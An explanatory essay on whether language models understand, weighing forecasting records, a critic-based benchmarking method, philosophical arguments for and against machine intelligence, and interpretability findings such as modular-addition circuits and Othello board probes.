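Progress has outpaced expectations despite the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

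Todd had himself predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but models reached 94% by September. Specialists also had trouble judging the pace of progress. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt put models at about the level of a contest problem, and The Algorithmic Bridge considered that estimate obsolete by May. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), written in September, Litt found it hard to imagine the trend continuing for another year but expected it to.

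Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had passed $100 billion by July. Customers can't be paying for memorised benchmark answers, so revenue is useful evidence that the models do something of value. It doesn't show which abilities customers are paying for, and a product can sell well even if users have to correct its mistakes.

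Forecasting errors are better evidence against the pessimistic predictions of August 2025 than for genuine understanding, because someone could have predicted every score correctly and still believed that the models reached them through intensive training on checkable tasks.

### Tests that people can't mark

As models take on harder problems, evaluators may become unable to write suitable questions or recognise correct answers. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this the post-comprehension regime. Their solution relies on the fact that confirming a particular mistake is often easier than checking a whole answer. Someone who can't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to see that a counterexample refutes one of its steps.

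In this method, one model writes a question and its own answer, and the other models try to find fault with both. If a criticism succeeds, the question is dropped. Otherwise another model answers it, and the model that wrote the question either accepts the answer or points to a specific flaw. A panel of uninvolved models votes on the disputed point, and people decide when the panel isn't unanimous. An answer counts as correct if no critic can show that it is wrong or too obscure to check.

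The results give each model two ratings, one for answering questions and one for setting them. The chance that a model answers a question successfully is

1 / (1 + e^(−(β − α − δ))),

where β is the model's strength at answering, α is the author's strength at setting hard questions, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's average. If β is 2, α is 1 and δ is 0, the model succeeds 73% of the time. For a question with a δ of 1, its chance drops to 50%. No one has to label the questions as easy or hard in advance.

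Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models. The ratings were stable and correlated with results on ordinary benchmarks. The rankings also stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges, an encouraging sign that the method could still work if every person were weaker than the models under test.

The method can still accept a wrong answer if all the critics miss the same error, which is a real risk for models trained on similar data. It also works only where critics can point to a specific fault, such as a failed test or an invalid step. A poor research proposal may contain no such fault, so the method offers little help with the kind of judgement that *TASTE* measures.

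## Inferring understanding from success and from inner workings

People usually judge whether others understand something by what they say and do. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that by the same standard, current language models have general intelligence. Their article appeared in the journal *Nature* in February, and its argument has four premises:

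1. A system has general intelligence if it has a wide range of cognitive abilities and is good at them. It need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or surpass people.
2. People credit one another with general intelligence because it best explains how they talk and solve problems.
3. Current models talk and solve problems at a comparable level.
4. The same behaviour should count equally for people and machines, unless they differ in some relevant way.

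If all four are true, current models have general intelligence. The argument extends to understanding. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes the argument's four writers as saying that we infer people's understanding from their behaviour and don't look inside their heads "to verify understanding".

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 study people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal olympiad mathematics. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require of models because few people achieve it. Models had reached the lower two levels by February, before they solved famous open problems.

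Chen and colleagues also answer critics who say that language models have no internal model of the world. They reply that any system has one if it can work out what would happen under different conditions. But this defines a world model by behaviour, so it doesn't answer Searle, whose man in the Chinese room could give correct predictions without understanding them.

They answer critics who say that intelligence requires a body by pointing out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking had been seeing and hearing all his life, so his case doesn't show that anyone could acquire the same understanding from text alone. They also reject the objection that models need far more examples than children do, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess,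 but general intelligence arguably includes the ability to learn new things quickly, which is how Chollet defines intelligence.

They accuse critics of changing the standard after each success. The charge is fair against someone who said that no machine would ever win an olympiad medal and now says that olympiad problems never required intelligence. But a success can also expose a fault in the test, as it did when BERT picked the right statements by looking for "not". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the opposite accusation in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that "artificial general intelligence" originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people who announce its arrival have replaced this with success on tests. Both sides could avoid the problem by saying in advance which results would change their minds. They might still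 disagree because, as *Turing cycles* (2026) argues, human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities, and models may have it in one sense but not in another.

### What we already know about people and machines

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the premise that the same behaviour should count equally. In a comment on Daily Nous, he points out that a large enough lookup table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. He thinks it is reasonable to use our knowledge that other people have brains like ours and didn't get their answers from a table. Similarly, a glance is usually enough to recognise real fruit, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

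Probability theory shows how much this background knowledge matters. Suppose a system either has a general method or has memorised answers. After it succeeds on a test,

new odds = old odds × P(success if it has a general method) / P(success if it memorised answers).

The table uses invented numbers. A system with a general method and one with memorised answers are assumed to do equally well on published questions, but on a new problem the general method has a 90% chance of success and memorised answers have a 1% chance.

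| | Odds of a general method before the test | After success on published questions | After success on a new problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 8,910 to 1 |
| Model | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 90 to 1 |

Maudlin is therefore right that the same score can justify different conclusions about a person and a model. But the difference matters less as models succeed on new problems, because the evidence becomes strong enough to outweigh the initial suspicion. He would still object that a general method needn't be intelligent, since he thinks a system must produce its answers in a way suitably similar to ours.

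Quattrociocchi and colleagues report that when people and models rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts using different criteria. If the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models remained confident. This is good evidence that matching verdicts can hide a difference in judgement. However, researchers could see the difference in the models' behaviour by looking at confidence as well as verdicts, so the result supports broader tests as much as it supports examining models' inner workings.

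They also discount AI proofs of some of Erdős's problems, since the proofs mostly recombined existing techniques and a problem can stay open because it is obscure. The Riemann hypothesis is too well known for the point about obscurity to apply.

The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, whose blog Leiter Reports hosted a long debate on the article (*Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*), has a different worry. Judges write opinions that give only legal reasons, but he thinks some of their decisions depend on unstated views about, for example, economic policy. Models learn from the written opinions, so they decide cases more like law students than judges. One participant replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. A person who had read only the opinions would probably make the same mistake.

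### What the training objective explains

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) points to another difference between people and models. He says Chen and colleagues treat both as equal black boxes, to be judged only by their outputs, although engineers built language models and know that they work by optimising next-token prediction. Vannacci considers this enough to explain the models' behaviour without mentioning understanding. We have no such alternative explanation for what people do, he argues, because nobody fully knows how minds work.

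Vannacci would accept that a machine was intelligent if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain what it did. No computer program could meet that condition, because everything a program does results from its mechanism. People might not meet it either if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. He could reply that people would still be intelligent because the concept of intelligence comes from studying them, but then a known mechanism wouldn't be enough to rule intelligence out.

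Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that knowing what training rewards also doesn't reveal what a model has learned. Similarly, knowing that natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring doesn't explain how a bat catches moths in the dark, which someone can only find out by studying the bat.

The network that learned modular addition is a clear example, because it used two very different methods under a single objective. Its sums wrapped around at 113, so 55 + 71 gave 126 − 113 = 13. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on some of the 113² = 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to almost 100%. Throughout training, the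 researchers penalised large parameters, which favours simple methods over long lists of answers.

By examining the network and disabling parts of it, they worked out the new method. The network treats each number as an angle on a circle with 113 steps and adds the angles using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

Going past the top of the circle leads back to the start, so the wrapping happens automatically. To add a and b, the network gives every possible answer c a score of

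cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where k is the number of times the full set of 113 numbers goes around the circle. The right answer always scores 1, but on a single circle some wrong answers score nearly as much. The network solves this by adding the scores from five circles with different values of k. Even two circles help, as the scores for 55 + 71 show, using values of k chosen for illustration.

| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 20 | Total |
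|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.998 | 1.58 |

"It was trained to predict the next token" was true of the network both when it had only memorised answers and when it could add. We therefore can't use that description to determine whether a larger model is recalling answers or working them out.

### Simulated reasoning

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) thinks such discoveries are irrelevant. He compares AI developers to stage magicians, whose tricks may become more convincing but can never become real magic, because their methods are the wrong kind. For the same reason, he denies that the question is which explanation best fits the evidence.

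Whether a simulation is the real thing depends on what it simulates. A computer that simulates addition produces a real sum, even though one that simulates a storm produces no rain. Feser's conclusion therefore needs a further premise, which he takes from Searle, that programs respond only to the form of symbols and never to their meaning. People who accept that premise won't change their minds because of a test score or a discovery about a network's inner workings.

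Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, hold that simulating reasoning is reasoning, just as simulating addition is adding. They define reasoning as solving problems or producing new information through one's own intellectual capacity. Reasoning models do this by imitating a person thinking aloud, checking what they have written and trying again. Kempt and Lavie want to stop calling models "stochastic parrots", which recombine words they have heard, because a parrot can't learn from its own utterances.

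Kempt and Lavie don't think this amounts to understanding. Children also learn to reason partly by copying others, and adults use shortcuts whose principles they have never grasped. In Kempt and Lavie's view, models lack common sense and experience of the world, which makes their reasoning brittle, and one wrong step can spoil everything that follows. Someone who holds this position can accept the mathematical results of 2026 as reasoning and still doubt that the models understand mathematics. But Kempt and Lavie mostly assume that models lack the relevant internal representations, which researchers can check by looking inside the models.

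### The board inside an Othello network

One way to look is probing. Researchers choose a feature, such as whether a text mentions a bridge, and record the numbers inside the network, called activations, as it processes texts with and without the feature. They then train a small separate program, the probe, to detect the feature from the activations alone, and test it on new texts. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies the activations x by a list of weights w and adds a constant b:

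score = w · x + b.

A positive score means the feature is present. For example, with activations (0.9, −0.2), weights (2, 1) and a constant of −1, the score is 1.8 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.6, so the probe detects a bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz describe how two teams used probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the other colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. Li and colleagues trained the network only on such lists, without the rules or a picture of the board. They kept a quarter of the possible games out of its training, and it learned to make legal moves even in those.

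The team wanted to know whether the network kept track of the board. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly, while more complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. These low error rates didn't settle the question, because a powerful probe might work out the board itself from information the network never used in that form. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and these read every square almost perfectly. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so describing the board from the current player's side lets it use the same rule for both.

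A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. Suppose a row contains a black disc, then a white one, then an empty square. Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the researchers change the network's record of the white disc to black, the move no longer traps anything in that row. When both teams made changes of this kind, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so its record of the board was helping to determine its moves.

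This is strong evidence against the idea that predicting the next token can only produce surface statistics, but much weaker evidence that language models keep an accurate record of the wider world, which, unlike an Othello board, has no fixed set of squares. Even the Othello network seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board towards the end of a game, possibly because simpler rules were enough when few moves remained.

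### Orbits without gravity

Accurate predictions can also come from a model that hasn't learned the law behind them. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the paths of planets. According to Newton, these depend on the gravitational force

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned this law, they examined how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information, which reveals the assumptions it brings to a problem.

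The network predicted the paths very well, but its assumptions weren't Newton's. The formula the researchers found to match its predictions of force made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) adds that this network was about the size of GPT-2 and that even 20 billion tokens of training data didn't produce a representation of gravity. The paper contrasts Newton's law with the earlier work of Johannes Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits without explaining their cause.

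An astronomer can predict a planet's path by continuing its ellipse, without knowing about gravity. But the ellipse alone doesn't provide enough information to work out how the Sun's pull on the Earth would change if the Sun's mass doubled. With Newton's law, the astronomer can calculate that the pull would double too. Chen and colleagues require a model of the world to support answers to questions like this, so predicting ordinary orbits isn't enough.

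The result shows that even near-perfect predictions on familiar cases are weak evidence about which law, if any, a model has learned. It doesn't show that language models lack Newton's law, since they were trained on many physics books and this network was trained only on orbits. It also doesn't show that the network understood nothing, because Kepler's descriptions were a great achievement.

### Puzzles grouped by operation

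Researchers may also find a different internal structure from the one they expected. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the activations of Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read the examples for each of their grid puzzles. For a given property, such as the intended concept, they measured how often a puzzle's activations were closer to those of a puzzle that shared the property than to those of one that didn't. Chance would give 50%. The table gives the results at the stage of processing where grouping by operation was strongest.

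| Property | How often puzzles sharing it were closer |
|---|---|
| Operation, such as recolouring or moving objects | 73.4% |
| Intended concept, such as "inside and outside" | 64.5% |
| Layout of the grid | 62.5% |
| Way of selecting objects | 57.7% |

The model therefore grouped puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by the concept the designers intended. Puzzles with the same operation also tend to look alike, but comparing only visually similar puzzles reduced the figure for operations by less than two points.

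Grouping puzzles by operation isn't necessarily a mistake, because a solver needs to know whether to recolour an object or remove it, and two puzzles about containment may require different actions. The concept might also become more prominent later, when the model writes out its reasoning. Mondorf and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so they can't tell whether the model used these groups to solve the puzzles.

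The results from their very small network are a reason not to read too much into tidy groups. Its figure for operations was 86.2%, well above Qwen's, but with the same three examples per puzzle it got only 17.6% of the test grids right, compared with Qwen's 63.5%.

### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose identifying understanding by the mechanisms inside a model. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels:

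- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they raised its activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and can keep track of changes, as the Othello network did.
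- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them. Their main example is modular addition.

Under this scheme, the verdict on a model can differ from task to task. A model may add with a general method, recall a date from memory and use a shortcut to answer a medical question. These mechanisms exist side by side, as in Beckmann and Queloz's account of the ABAB poem, so a model can solve one problem impressively and make a foolish mistake on the next.

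Implementing a rule may not be enough for understanding. The hour hand of a clock adds hours by rotation, much as the network adds numbers, but nobody thinks the clock understands arithmetic. One difference is that the network learned its method from examples, while a clockmaker designed the clock. Understanding may also require breadth, which is why Chen and colleagues exclude pocket calculators. Breadth is easier to establish with a wide range of tests than by studying one circuit.

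### What internal evidence can add to a score

Internal evidence is most useful when two methods give the same answers. In the addition network, the researchers disabled the general method to see how well the network did from memory alone, then disabled everything else to test the general method alone. Scores on the training sums could not have distinguished memorization from the general method. Knowing a model's method also lets researchers predict where it will fail in untested cases.

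Failing to find a representation is weaker evidence than finding one, because researchers may have looked for the wrong thing. If the Othello studies had ended with the linear probes for black and white, people might have concluded that the network had no clear record of the board.

Finding a mechanism also doesn't show how often a model uses it. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers have traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku detects that it is nearing the end of a line of text, and how other models compare numbers or answer multiple-choice questions. Each finding explains one kind of task, whereas a benchmark score averages results on hundreds of questions, which a model may answer using different mechanisms. Outside researchers can look for these mechanisms in open models, but they depend on the developers for systems such as GPT-5, whose parameters are not public.
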